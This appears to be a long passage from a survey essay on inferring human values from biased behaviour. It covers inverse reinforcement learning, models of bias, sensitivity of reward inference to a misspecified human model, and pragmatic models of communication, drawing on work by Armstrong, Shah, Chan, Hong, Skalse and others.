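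Lieder and Griffiths applied this to anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull people's estimates towards it. Suppose someone's first guess is 100 units too low, and each adjustment halves the remaining error. She loses 1 point for every unit of error in her final guess and 5 points for the effort of each adjustment. She loses the fewest points, 26.25, by making four adjustments, which leave her guess 6.25 units too low. If she loses 20 points per adjustment instead, she should stop after two, with a guess 25 units too low. In both cases her final guess is still biased towards the anchor, but adjusting it further would lose her more points in effort than it would save in accuracy.

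An observer could use this theory as a prior over planners, giving more probability to those that use computation efficiently. In the example, the effort each adjustment takes determines the size of the bias, so the observer has to infer one number instead of a separate error for every question. The theory could also weaken the conjecture that a sensible account of a person must be very complex, since a few principles might generate a long list of biases.

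The prior would make some degenerate accounts improbable, such as one in which the planner ignores its reward function, because such a planner isn't an efficient way to pursue anything. But the greedy account, in which the smoker wants exactly what he does, would remain plausible. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward takes very little computation and, on that account, never loses him any reward. The observer would still need some assumption about what people are likely to want.

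In their 2018 paper, Armstrong and Mindermann accepted that the approach could in theory redefine many biases as optimal for minds with limited computing power in some ancestral range of environments, and so provide a prior over planners. But working this out in practice seemed extremely difficult to them, and the approach assumed that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they considered certainly false. If reproduction is the standard of success, for instance, a couple who use contraception because they don't want children are making a mistake.

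The objection about evolution is weaker where people improve their strategies through their own experience. A chess player can learn how far ahead it is worth looking, and Jacob and colleagues later inferred this kind of planning budget from behaviour without relying on evolution. But in chess the observer can be fairly sure that the player wants to win. To judge whether the smoker's thinking is efficient, the observer has to know his goal, which is what it was supposed to infer.

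### Whether a powerful machine needs a utility function

In the second part of the sequence, Shah questioned the need for ambitious value learning. The usual argument for it begins with the claim that a superintelligent machine must maximise expected utility, because others could otherwise exploit it. Maximising even a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic, so the designers' only hope would be to give the machine the right one.

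Shah replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can always write a function that rewards exactly what the machine does, as in the greedy account of the smoker. Knowing that a superintelligent machine will maximise some utility function therefore does not help predict what it will do. Shah still thought people might choose to build machines that pursue goals, and he agreed that a machine designed to maximise a simple utility function would be dangerous. But he thought designers could choose not to build such machines.

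Shah suggested several alternatives. A machine could try to do what its overseers want while leaving them able to correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. It could learn human norms and follow them while carrying out a task. Several limited AI services could keep one another in check. Machines could also learn what people want in particular domains, which he called "narrow value learning".

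Shah believed that any plan for good long-term outcomes would need continual feedback from people. When he summarised the bias-learning experiments in July 2019, he said he would rather build a system that starts with an adequate understanding of human preferences and keeps learning as it acts. Such a system could correct some of its mistakes about a person, provided the person noticed them and the system accepted the correction.

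Researchers still need to understand human error. Shah advised them to ask what every proposal assumes about the feedback people give. If a helpful machine asks the smoker for instructions late in the evening, he may well tell it to fetch his cigarettes. The machine needs some reason to give more weight to what he said in the morning.

### Impossible, impractical or unnecessary

None of these researchers claimed that human values were impossible to learn under all assumptions. The 2018 proof concerns an observer who makes no normative assumptions, and Armstrong's agenda was an attempt to find suitable ones. Shah expected the result to be a problem in theory but not in practice, which was also his view of other no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning.

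Wei Dai, a regular contributor to discussions of AI alignment, raised the most basic doubt. He pointed out that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so putting someone in many simulated environments may not reveal a single utility function. Shah answered that if this were true, any framework for finding a person's true utility function would fail.

Dai then suggested a solution in which the machine would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn those values only from lives of that kind. Shah pointed out that this also contains a model of mistakes, in which people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. Dai replied that he was almost certainly wrong about how he wanted his own life to go as well.

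Christiano, like Steinhardt and Evans, mainly thought that ambitious value learning was beyond the methods of the time. He still called inferring goals from behaviour a "particularly promising angle" on AI safety and wanted researchers to study mistakes more closely. Steinhardt and Evans also considered IRL a promising route overall, but wanted to warn people about its pitfalls. Better models of bias could answer at least part of the criticism.

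Shah argued that the project was probably unnecessary. His argument depends on whether people can build highly capable machines that don't pursue a fixed long-term goal, so better models of bias can't refute it. According to the Cambridge notice, for anyone who thinks of AI as pursuing long-term goals, ambitious value learning is almost the only way to solve the problem. Shah presented his strongest claims as impressions rather than settled beliefs, and expected many researchers to disagree.

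### Preferences as the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are an inadequate target because they don't adequately represent human values. Knowing that a smoker would prefer to quit doesn't reveal whether he is worried about his health or wants to set an example to his children. People may also hold values they can't trade off at any definite rate, so a utility function that ranks every outcome would include comparisons they have never made.

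Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. An assistant could then be honest with the smoker about the risks and respect his decisions without first inferring his reward function. This makes the task easier, but the people negotiating the standards can be biased or badly informed too. Somebody would also have to write a rule for which decision the assistant should respect when the smoker's decisions conflict.

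Other writers kept the more ambitious aim. *New year, new research agenda post* aims for an understanding of human preferences good enough to write down a principled way of modelling people, which would include their preferences about how a machine should model them. Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) proposes basing value learning on the moral intuitions that people share because they evolved them. A machine could respect an intuition about fairness whether or not that intuition helps anyone reproduce, so the proposal doesn't make reproduction the machine's goal. But shared intuitions are unlikely to settle whether a particular man wants to smoke.

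Another reader of Shah's sequence had asked whether a machine could treat the values it learns as "interim", because people are still working out what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, the 2026 paper on demonstrators who are still discovering their own rewards, provides part of the mathematics for this. But it assumes that those rewards are fixed, and Dai had objected that a person's experiences may change what they value.

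## When irrational behaviour reveals more than rational behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that human errors can reveal what people want as well as hide it. Critics of ambitious value learning mostly treated errors as hiding it. In the paper's simulations, an observer that knew exactly how a demonstrator was biased could often learn more about the demonstrator's reward function than it could have from a perfectly rational demonstrator. But an observer that mistook the bias for random noise could do worse than one that made no inference at all.

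Alice's lapse at the donut shop sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café. A diner with the same tastes who doesn't discount would go straight to the café, which would set only a lower limit.

### Biases as changes to one equation

To compare many biases, Chan and colleagues expressed each one as a change to the Bellman equation, which describes optimal planning in an MDP:

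V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′) ]

Value iteration, the algorithm that the 2019 network imitated, solves this equation in rounds. The only difference here is that the reward r can also depend on the next state. Changing one part of the equation produces a planner with a particular bias.

| Part altered | Bias | How the planner differs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | Boltzmann noise | Averages over actions, with more weight on better ones |
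| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raises each probability to the power n, then rescales |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescales |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Uses the logarithm of 1 plus the size of a gain or loss, and multiplies losses by c |
| Sum | Extremal | Cares about the peak reward instead of the total |
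| Discount | Myopic discount | Uses a smaller γ |
| Discount | Myopic value iteration | Looks only h steps ahead |
| Discount | Hyperbolic discounting | Drops γ and divides by 1 + k × V(s′) |

Suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time. With n = 2, the planner acts as if it succeeded 99% of the time, and with n = 0.1, as if it succeeded 55% of the time. Now suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and one is worth one unit more than the other. An optimist with ω = 1 acts as if the better outcome had a probability of 73%.

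The hyperbolic discounter here differs from the ones in the 2016 paper. If there are no other rewards on the way, she values a reward R that is d steps away at R/(1 + dkR). The reciprocal of this value grows by k with each step of distance, whatever R is, so her ranking of two rewards never changes as she approaches them. She is impatient, but she doesn't abandon her plans as Alice does. The results for this bias therefore don't cover the reversals that make the smoker hard to interpret.

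### Measuring what behaviour reveals

Chan and colleagues scored each inference by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. If four reward functions are equally probable at the start, the log loss is 1.386. It falls to 0 if the observer becomes certain of the right one, but rises to 6.9 if the observer gives the right one a probability of 1 in 1,000, so a confident mistake scores much worse than ignorance.

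The mutual information between the reward function and the policy is the average amount by which the policy reduces the log loss of an observer with the right model of the planner:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H(reward) is the average log loss before the observer has seen anything, and H(reward | policy) is the average log loss after it has seen the whole policy. No method of inference can reduce the average log loss by more than the difference between the two.

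One of the paper's proofs uses a single state with two actions, one worth 0 and the other worth θ, a positive whole number. A rational demonstrator always takes the better action, so its choices don't reveal how much better that action is. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. The table shows the probabilities for β = 1.

| θ | Rational demonstrator takes the better action | Boltzmann demonstrator takes the better action |
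| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% |
| 3 | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% |

If these four values of θ are equally probable, the rational policy has a mutual information of 0 with θ. The Boltzmann policy has the maximum, 1.386, because an observer who knows the exact percentage can work out θ.

This result is about the whole policy, but a real observer sees only individual choices. A single choice by the Boltzmann demonstrator reduces the log loss by about 0.05 on average, and the observer would need hundreds of choices to reliably distinguish a 95% rate from a 98% rate. The observer also has to know β, because the rates depend only on β multiplied by θ.

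A machine needs to know the margin because it may face choices that the demonstrator never did, where it cannot copy even someone who always chooses well. Suppose it has to choose between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 2 in 7 chance of gaining θ and a 5 in 7 chance of losing 1. On average, the gamble is worth taking if θ is at least 3, but not if θ is 1 or 2. The machine cannot tell from the rational demonstrator's choices whether to take it.

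Chan and colleagues also proved that an irrational planner can have this advantage without random noise, revealing the reward function completely in a case where a rational planner reveals nothing. Their example is contrived, because the planner assigns a different policy to each reward function, like a code. People who give demonstrations sometimes choose their actions to be informative, but someone with an ordinary bias isn't trying to communicate.

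### Lakes, cars and random worlds

To see whether more familiar biases help, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. An observer who had seen no behaviour would have a log loss of 4.16. The researchers simulated demonstrators with different strengths of each bias, recorded them for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and gave the observer the correct planner. They computed the posterior exactly, so differences in the results came from the behaviour, not from approximations.

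Every bias except the prospect-theory one had at least one setting that was more informative than rationality, given enough data. The advantage was greatest with 30 steps, where strong optimism (ω = 3.16) gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. The name "illusion of control" is misleading for n = 0.1, since this demonstrator thinks outcomes are more random than they are.

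These are the best settings for each bias, picked from the results. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The experiment shows that a bias can be informative, but it gives no reason to expect real people to be biased to the degree that helps an observer most.

A second test, on a grid that represents a frozen lake, shows more clearly why a bias can help the observer. The demonstrator loses 10 points if he falls into a hole, and can reach two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4. In one layout, a rational demonstrator walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the other reward is worth 1 or nothing. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything to him, so the observer can infer from his route whether he values it, which the rational demonstrator's route doesn't reveal.

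The third test was a driving simulation. The driver wanted to move into the right-hand lane, which contained two slower cars, while keeping up his speed. His reward function gave one of four weights to speed, and the observer had to infer which. Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned, and tested a faster method that estimates a single set of reward weights instead of a probability for each candidate. In the table, a similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are in the same proportions as the true ones. A return of 1 means a car using the estimate drives as well as possible, and a return of 0 means it scores the same as a car driving straight on at a constant speed.

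| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of estimated weights | Return from using the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because he merged between the other two cars whatever his speed weight was. The observer's log loss was close to 1.386, the value for guessing among the four weights. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver with a high enough speed weight tried to overtake by going off the road, while drivers with lower weights merged.

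The log losses suggest that the observer learned little beyond which of these two manoeuvres the driver chose. If two of the four weights lead to each manoeuvre, seeing the manoeuvre leaves two equally probable candidates and a log loss of 0.693. If only the highest weight leads to overtaking, the log loss is 0 for that driver and 1.099 for the other three, which averages 0.824. The values 0.693 and 0.824 almost exactly match the scores for horizons of 3 and 5.

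The driving results also depend on convenient choices. The simulated drivers did not behave randomly, so the researchers had to supply what they call a "fake" model of noise. Four similar merges are hard to tell apart only if the observer expects differences that small to occur by chance. For the faster method, the researchers started the search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck. The similarity scores therefore show only whether the search stayed near those weights, and it might not have found them from a different starting point.

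### Mistaking a bias for noise

In all these tests, the observer knew the demonstrator's bias and its strength. Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 instead. In the random MDPs, this affected the inference much more than the demonstrator's particular bias did. The inference could be so poor that the observer would have had a lower log loss by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its prior.

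In the frozen lake example, a demonstrator who looks no more than four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for him to consider. An observer that expects only random errors assumes he considered both, so his choice misleads it into inferring that the larger reward can't be worth much more to him than the smaller one. His short-sightedness is informative only to an observer that knows about it.

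How bad this looks depends partly on the choice of log loss as the measure. In the 2019 experiment by Shah and colleagues, an observer who wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality still did far better than one who chose a reward function at random. The two experiments used different worlds and amounts of data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But an observer can have a very high log loss because they are confidently wrong about how much someone values each thing, and still be right about what that person values most.

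A partly correct model often improved on the Boltzmann assumption. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but had the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noise. So did an observer who confused two forms of the same bias, believing the demonstrator had a low discount factor when he actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for general limits on how much harm a wrong model can do.

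This suggests that an observer who knows the smoker discounts hyperbolically could do better than the Boltzmann rule without knowing his exact discount rate. However, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the observer would need a precise model to learn more from him than from a rational person. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that the smoker's behaviour alone can't establish which type of bias he has.

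### Could real people be this informative?

Chan and colleagues simulated their demonstrators because researchers can't choose which biases a person has, and most people have several at once. They also point out that testing with real people is circular. To check an inferred reward function, a researcher needs the person's true one, but asking for it and inferring it from behaviour both require an assumption about the person's biases. If that assumption is wrong, the test could confirm an inference that makes the same mistake.

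The paper suggests training people to act irrationally when they give demonstrations, for example by planning only a short way ahead. This would partly solve the problem of identifying the bias, since the researchers would have chosen it. But people would have to follow the instruction accurately, and the paper doesn't test whether they can. The method would also work only for deliberate lessons, whereas researchers hoped to learn values from records of ordinary life.

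The paper argues that its findings are good news because learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them rational. That is plausible, but the learning still isn't easy. Even with thousands of complete policies and known rewards to learn from, the 2019 network improved only modestly on the Boltzmann assumption.

An observer can correct for a bias only if different goals still lead to different behaviour. The network that Schwarzer and colleagues trained could correct for an arm that reached for the wrong place because different goals still produced different movements. If every goal had produced the same movement, the network could not have learned to infer the goal from the movement, however much training data it had.

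### Learning from difficult decisions

Behaviour can also reveal more when the decision is harder, even if the person is perfectly rational. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied people choosing between two options without knowing which is correct. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose test had ruled out a dangerous disease, so that decision reveals nothing about how much a person values freedom or public health. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, people with different values may decide differently.

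The main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Unnecessary treatment incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a real heart attack incurs a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is c × (1 − q) if he treats the patient and (1 − c) × q if he doesn't. He should therefore treat the patient whenever q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at a probability of 10% considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

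An observer can estimate c by finding the probability at which the doctor's decisions change. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to be 95% sure of finding c to within 0.05. If only a tenth as many patients have probabilities near c, the observer needs about ten times as many decisions. If every patient's probability is either 0 or 1, the observer can't learn c from any number of decisions, because all values of c between 0 and 1 lead to the same ones.

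The method can also allow for some systematic errors. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best possible use of them. If the observer knows this, it needs about as many decisions as it would for an optimal doctor. If it doesn't know which information he ignores, it can still recover c under certain technical conditions, but halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

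The observer needs to know each patient's true probability of a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that this is rarely known in practice, although it can be estimated from data. They also assume that the doctor minimises his expected cost. If he treats patients at a true risk of 10% because he believes their risk is 20%, the observer will think his c is 0.1 when it is really 0.2, and will mistake his overestimate of the risk for a preference for caution.

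Even with unlimited data, an observer who knows only that a doctor is close to optimal can't determine c exactly. But knowing a limit on the size of someone's mistakes can narrow the range of possible values. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines an optimal expert with others whose maximum shortfall the observer knows. Suppose an optimal diner chooses the café, and another diner with the same tastes chooses donuts. If the observer knows that the second diner's choice never loses her more than 1 unit, the café can be at most 1 unit better than the donuts.

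*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends this approach to groups in which everyone makes mistakes. The method keeps only the reward functions under which each person's shortfall stays within a given limit. The observer needs to know these limits, but not what kind of mistakes people make. To set a limit for the smoker, the observer would have to know how much he could be losing by smoking before it knew whether he wanted to quit.

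## How accurate a model of human error must be

Any model of human error will be wrong somewhere, so the chances of learning values from behaviour depend on how much a small inaccuracy distorts the inferred values. Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model often beat the Boltzmann rule, but only in simulations of a few biases. Skalse and Abate argue that the problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model always gives a mostly accurate reward function, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the reward function. Researchers have proved results that support each possibility.

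### A tiny quirk that reverses the inference

Hong and colleagues studied an observer that picks the reward function under which its model makes the recorded actions most probable. They describe a reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and measure the observer's error by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(real probability / predicted probability) over the actions a person takes. The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right, and about 0.026 if a diner chooses the café 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%.

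Their discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model the observer assumes and any actions it records, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose reward function the observer gets badly wrong. The recorded actions are even the ones this person is most likely to take.

In their example, a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ), which is highest when a equals θ. For instance, a could be the setting she chooses on a heating dial and θ her favourite setting. The observer sees her turn the dial to 1 and, assuming Boltzmann rationality, infers that her favourite setting is close to 1. It is actually close to 0, but a quirk makes her about a billion times more likely to choose settings in a minute interval around 1 than the model predicts. If that interval is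 a trillionth of the dial wide, she still chooses a setting inside it less than once in a thousand times. The model therefore describes her behaviour almost perfectly, but this one observation leads the observer to place her favourite setting at the wrong end of the dial.

Hong and colleagues state that the squared error in such cases is more than half the largest possible value. That can't be right when the inferred θ is in the middle of its range, because no other value is far enough away. Their construction still guarantees a serious error, about a quarter of the largest possible value.

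### When the error shrinks with the model

The dial example is unlikely to arise in practice, because the quirk affects exactly the setting that the observer happened to record, and she hardly ever chooses it. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming "strong log-concavity". As θ varies, the logarithm of the probability of any given action must follow a curve that bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. They then prove that

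expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

Because the curve bends, moving θ far from its best-fitting value makes the recorded actions much less probable. A small error in the model changes these probabilities only slightly on average, so it can't move the best-fitting value far. The assumption fails for the person with the heating dial, because her probability of choosing a setting near 1 jumps when θ falls below a threshold.

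The two theorems are compatible because only the discouraging one allows an adversary to design the person after seeing the record. The encouraging one averages over the records that a given person would actually produce, and it excludes people whose behaviour jumps in this way.

An error that grows only linearly can still be large. For a single choice between two options under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, where θ is the gap between their values, the multiplier 2/c is about 10 if θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ can be as large as 4, the multiplier is about 113, because at a gap of 4 a person already picks the better option 98% of the time, and a wider gap hardly changes her behaviour. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of about 1 in θ, on a range of only 0 to 4.

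Hong and colleagues also prove that the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is at most proportional to the size of the error. For a far-sighted person, this bound is too loose to be useful. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, mistaking a discount factor of 0.97 for 0.98 gives a bound of about 167.

The assumption can also fail without any strange quirk. In one small grid world, going up is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if θ is between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is therefore evidence for both a low and a high value of θ, and a slight error in the model could change which one an observer infers.

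### Tests with simulated and human players

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases cause the same problem. On three small grids, a simulated demonstrator could walk past lava to a distant goal or stop at a nearer place worth 1 unit. The observer had to infer the goal's value. Some demonstrators underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others discounted the future too steeply. In every case, when the observer's model diverged only slightly from the demonstrator's behaviour, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

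The same pattern appeared in the Lunar Lander game, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to play.

For the human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play the game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity, so they often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers used the network as the demonstrator and gave the observer a series of models, each a mixture of near-optimal play and the network's behaviour. As the network's share of the mixture rose, the error in the inferred position fell.

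This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the models by mixing in more of the correct one. Someone who doesn't know the correct model has to make improvements in other ways, such as adding one bias at a time, and these tests don't show that each addition would bring the model closer to how the person behaves. The observer also had only one number to infer in each test.

### Which planners can stand in for each other

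Skalse and Abate (2023) asked when an observer can safely assume that a person follows one planner when they actually follow another. In their setup, the observer has seen the person's whole policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed planner. The assumption is safe if this reward function is equivalent to the true one, whatever the person wants.

Two reward functions are equivalent by the looser of two standards if they have the same best policies. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among inferior ones.

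| Assumed planner | Errors it tolerates under the looser standard | Errors it tolerates under the stricter standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect optimality | None | None, and it can fail even when correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any planner that sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

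The Boltzmann rule is the most tolerant of the three. Suppose a diner goes to her favourite restaurant 60% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. Her worst mistakes are as common as her mildest, so she doesn't follow the Boltzmann rule, but an observer who assumes she does will still correctly infer her favourite. This guarantee doesn't extend to the smoker who wants to quit, because he takes the worse action on most evenings.

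### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

None of the three planners tolerates any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, even under the looser standard. In 2023 Skalse and Abate expected this to matter less if the error was small, since the inferred reward function would presumably be similar to the true one. They found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that a small error does not guarantee a similar reward function.

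The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learned reward function cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

This happens because some changes to a reward function cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose a commuter likes a scenic route 1 unit more than the direct one. Her discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes it is 0.98. The observer might infer that the scenic route also gives her a bonus of 1,000 on entry and a loss of 1,020.41 one step later. At 0.98 the bonus and the loss cancel, so this reward function predicts her behaviour as well as the true one does. At 0.99 the loss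 outweighs the bonus by about 10 units, so a machine that maximised the inferred reward using her true discount factor would avoid the route she prefers. If the observer's discount factor were closer to hers, a larger bonus and loss would have the same effect.

Errors in the transition probabilities cause a similar problem. If the observer thinks two outcomes of an action are equally likely, it can add 1,000 to the reward for one and subtract 1,000 from the other without changing any prediction. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the same change makes the action look 20 units better or worse than it is.

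Small errors about behaviour itself can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that if a planner's policy varies continuously with the reward function, there is no guarantee that a slight error in the observed policy will cause only a slight error in the inferred reward. Suppose two diners have opposite tastes, and for each of them β = 1 and the café and the donut shop differ in reward by 0.004. One chooses the café 50.1% of the time and the other 49.9%, so an observer could easily mistake one for the other. Diners with strong preferences and a very low β would behave in the same way, so the same mistake could lead the observer to get a strong preference backwards.

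Hong and colleagues' encouraging bound covers errors in both the discount factor and the transition probabilities. It seems to contradict these results, but it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which rules out accounts like the one with the cancelling bonus and loss. The observer in their grid worlds could change only the value of the goal, so it could not produce such an account. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a single best fit fails in most real cases. They also point out that two sets of rewards can be close in squared distance and still rank policies in opposite orders.

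Skalse and Abate's analysis describes the worst case, so a single pair of badly confused reward functions is enough to make a planner fail. Most people would dismiss the commuter's enormous bonus and loss as absurd. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, as long as the true one is still included. Ensuring this is much easier for the position of a landing pad than for everything a person values.

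### Misjudging which options a person had

An observer also needs to know which options the person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

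Simulated people demonstrated routes to a goal across grids containing lava. The robot knew that reaching the goal was worth 2 units and had to infer how much the person minded lava and long journeys. The table shows the mean regret over 24 runs for each kind of mistake. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the mistake helped. The "best option" is the best on either the person's list or the robot's.

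| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's mistake | Mean regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so the robot often behaved no worse. The values 0.04 and −0.04 are symmetric because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain if she would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if each arrangement is as likely as its reverse.

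The last row includes cases in which the robot learns the opposite of the truth. In one, the person can take only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's model omits the other route and wrongly includes several shorter ones with less lava. Her route is the worst in the model, so the robot infers that she wants a long journey through as much lava as possible.

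Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a person had too many options. If the robot's list includes everything she could have done, it will usually contain something worse than what she chose, so her choice won't look like the worst one. But this only works if she had at least two options. The shopper noticed only one packet, so a longer list wouldn't stop the robot from misreading her.

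### How rational to assume people are

An observer that keeps the Boltzmann rule still has to choose β. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) argue that β should depend on the kind of feedback, since comparing two routes may be much easier than demonstrating a good one. They estimated β by giving people known goals and measuring how well the participants pursued them.

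In the simulations, the observer used five responses for each of four known reward functions to estimate β, then five more to infer an unknown reward function. When the responses were very noisy, using the estimated β worked much better than setting β to 1, and almost as well as knowing the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it.

The Boltzmann formula explains the difference. Suppose someone picks an option worth 2 units less to her than the alternative. At β = 0.5, this mistake favours the reverse of her true preference by odds of 2.7 to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 7.4 to 1, and at β = 5 they are about 22,000 to 1. If she had chosen the better option, the odds would have favoured her true preference, but less strongly at a low β.

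Skalse and Abate found that the Boltzmann rule tolerates any error in β, but their observer sees the whole policy, including the exact probability of every action. In that case, a wrong β only rescales the rewards. An observer with five responses can't average out a mistake, so the weight it gives each response matters.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting β helped when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the peak of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic. The best value of β for an optimist varied widely from one goal to another, so an estimate from known goals didn't transfer to new ones. Even where fitting helped, an observer who knew the true bias often did much better.

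Seven people then took part in a user study, giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned goals. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β on four of the goals improved what the observer learned from demonstrations of the fifth, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could use a good estimate of β to decide which answers to rely on. The study was small, and its difficult controls made a benefit for demonstrations likely.

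### Improving models step by step

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people will lead to better inferences about what they want. Their theorem supports this under its assumptions, but it is hard to tell when a model has improved in the way the theorem requires. Their bound uses the divergence between a person's behaviour and what the model predicts given her true reward function. Researchers who don't know that function can't tell from better predictions alone that the bound has tightened, since the best predictor in the 2019 experiments had inferred a worthless reward function.

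Researchers can measure the right quantity in tasks with assigned goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but they then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals.

Some theoretical work from 2026, including *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, relies on weaker assumptions instead of more accurate models. If the assumption is a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of optimal, it is safer to set the limit too high, which keeps the true reward function among more candidates, than too low, which may exclude it. But any limit high enough to allow that the smoker wants to quit also allows that he wants to smoke.

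## Reading demonstrations, instructions and designed rewards as communication

Most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the demonstrator acts as she would if nobody were learning from her. But people who know they have an audience often choose their words and actions to inform it. An observer who expects this can also learn from what someone could have said or done but didn't. Cognitive scientists modelled this kind of inference to explain how listeners work out what speakers mean, and AI researchers later applied these models to demonstrations, instructions and even reward functions.

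### Literal and pragmatic listeners

If a friend says she ate some of the cookies, most people conclude that she left at least one, although "some" doesn't strictly rule out her having eaten them all. If she had eaten them all, she would probably have said so. Linguists call this kind of interpretation pragmatic. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned it into a calculation, which researchers now call the rational speech acts (RSA) model. (Goodman later co-wrote the 2016 paper on Alice and Beth.) The basic version has three layers, as *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) explains:

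- The literal listener knows only what words mean. When she hears a word, she considers every object it applies to equally likely.
- The speaker prefers words that would help the literal listener identify the right object.
- The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from the speaker's word to the object he meant.

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, derive the speaker's behaviour from the Boltzmann rule, with words in place of actions:

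P(word | object) ∝ exp(α × log P(object | word, literal listener))

The number α plays the same role as β. When it is 1, the speaker's probability of choosing a word is inversely proportional to the number of objects the word applies to. The pragmatic listener then calculates

P(object | word) ∝ P(word | object) × P(object)

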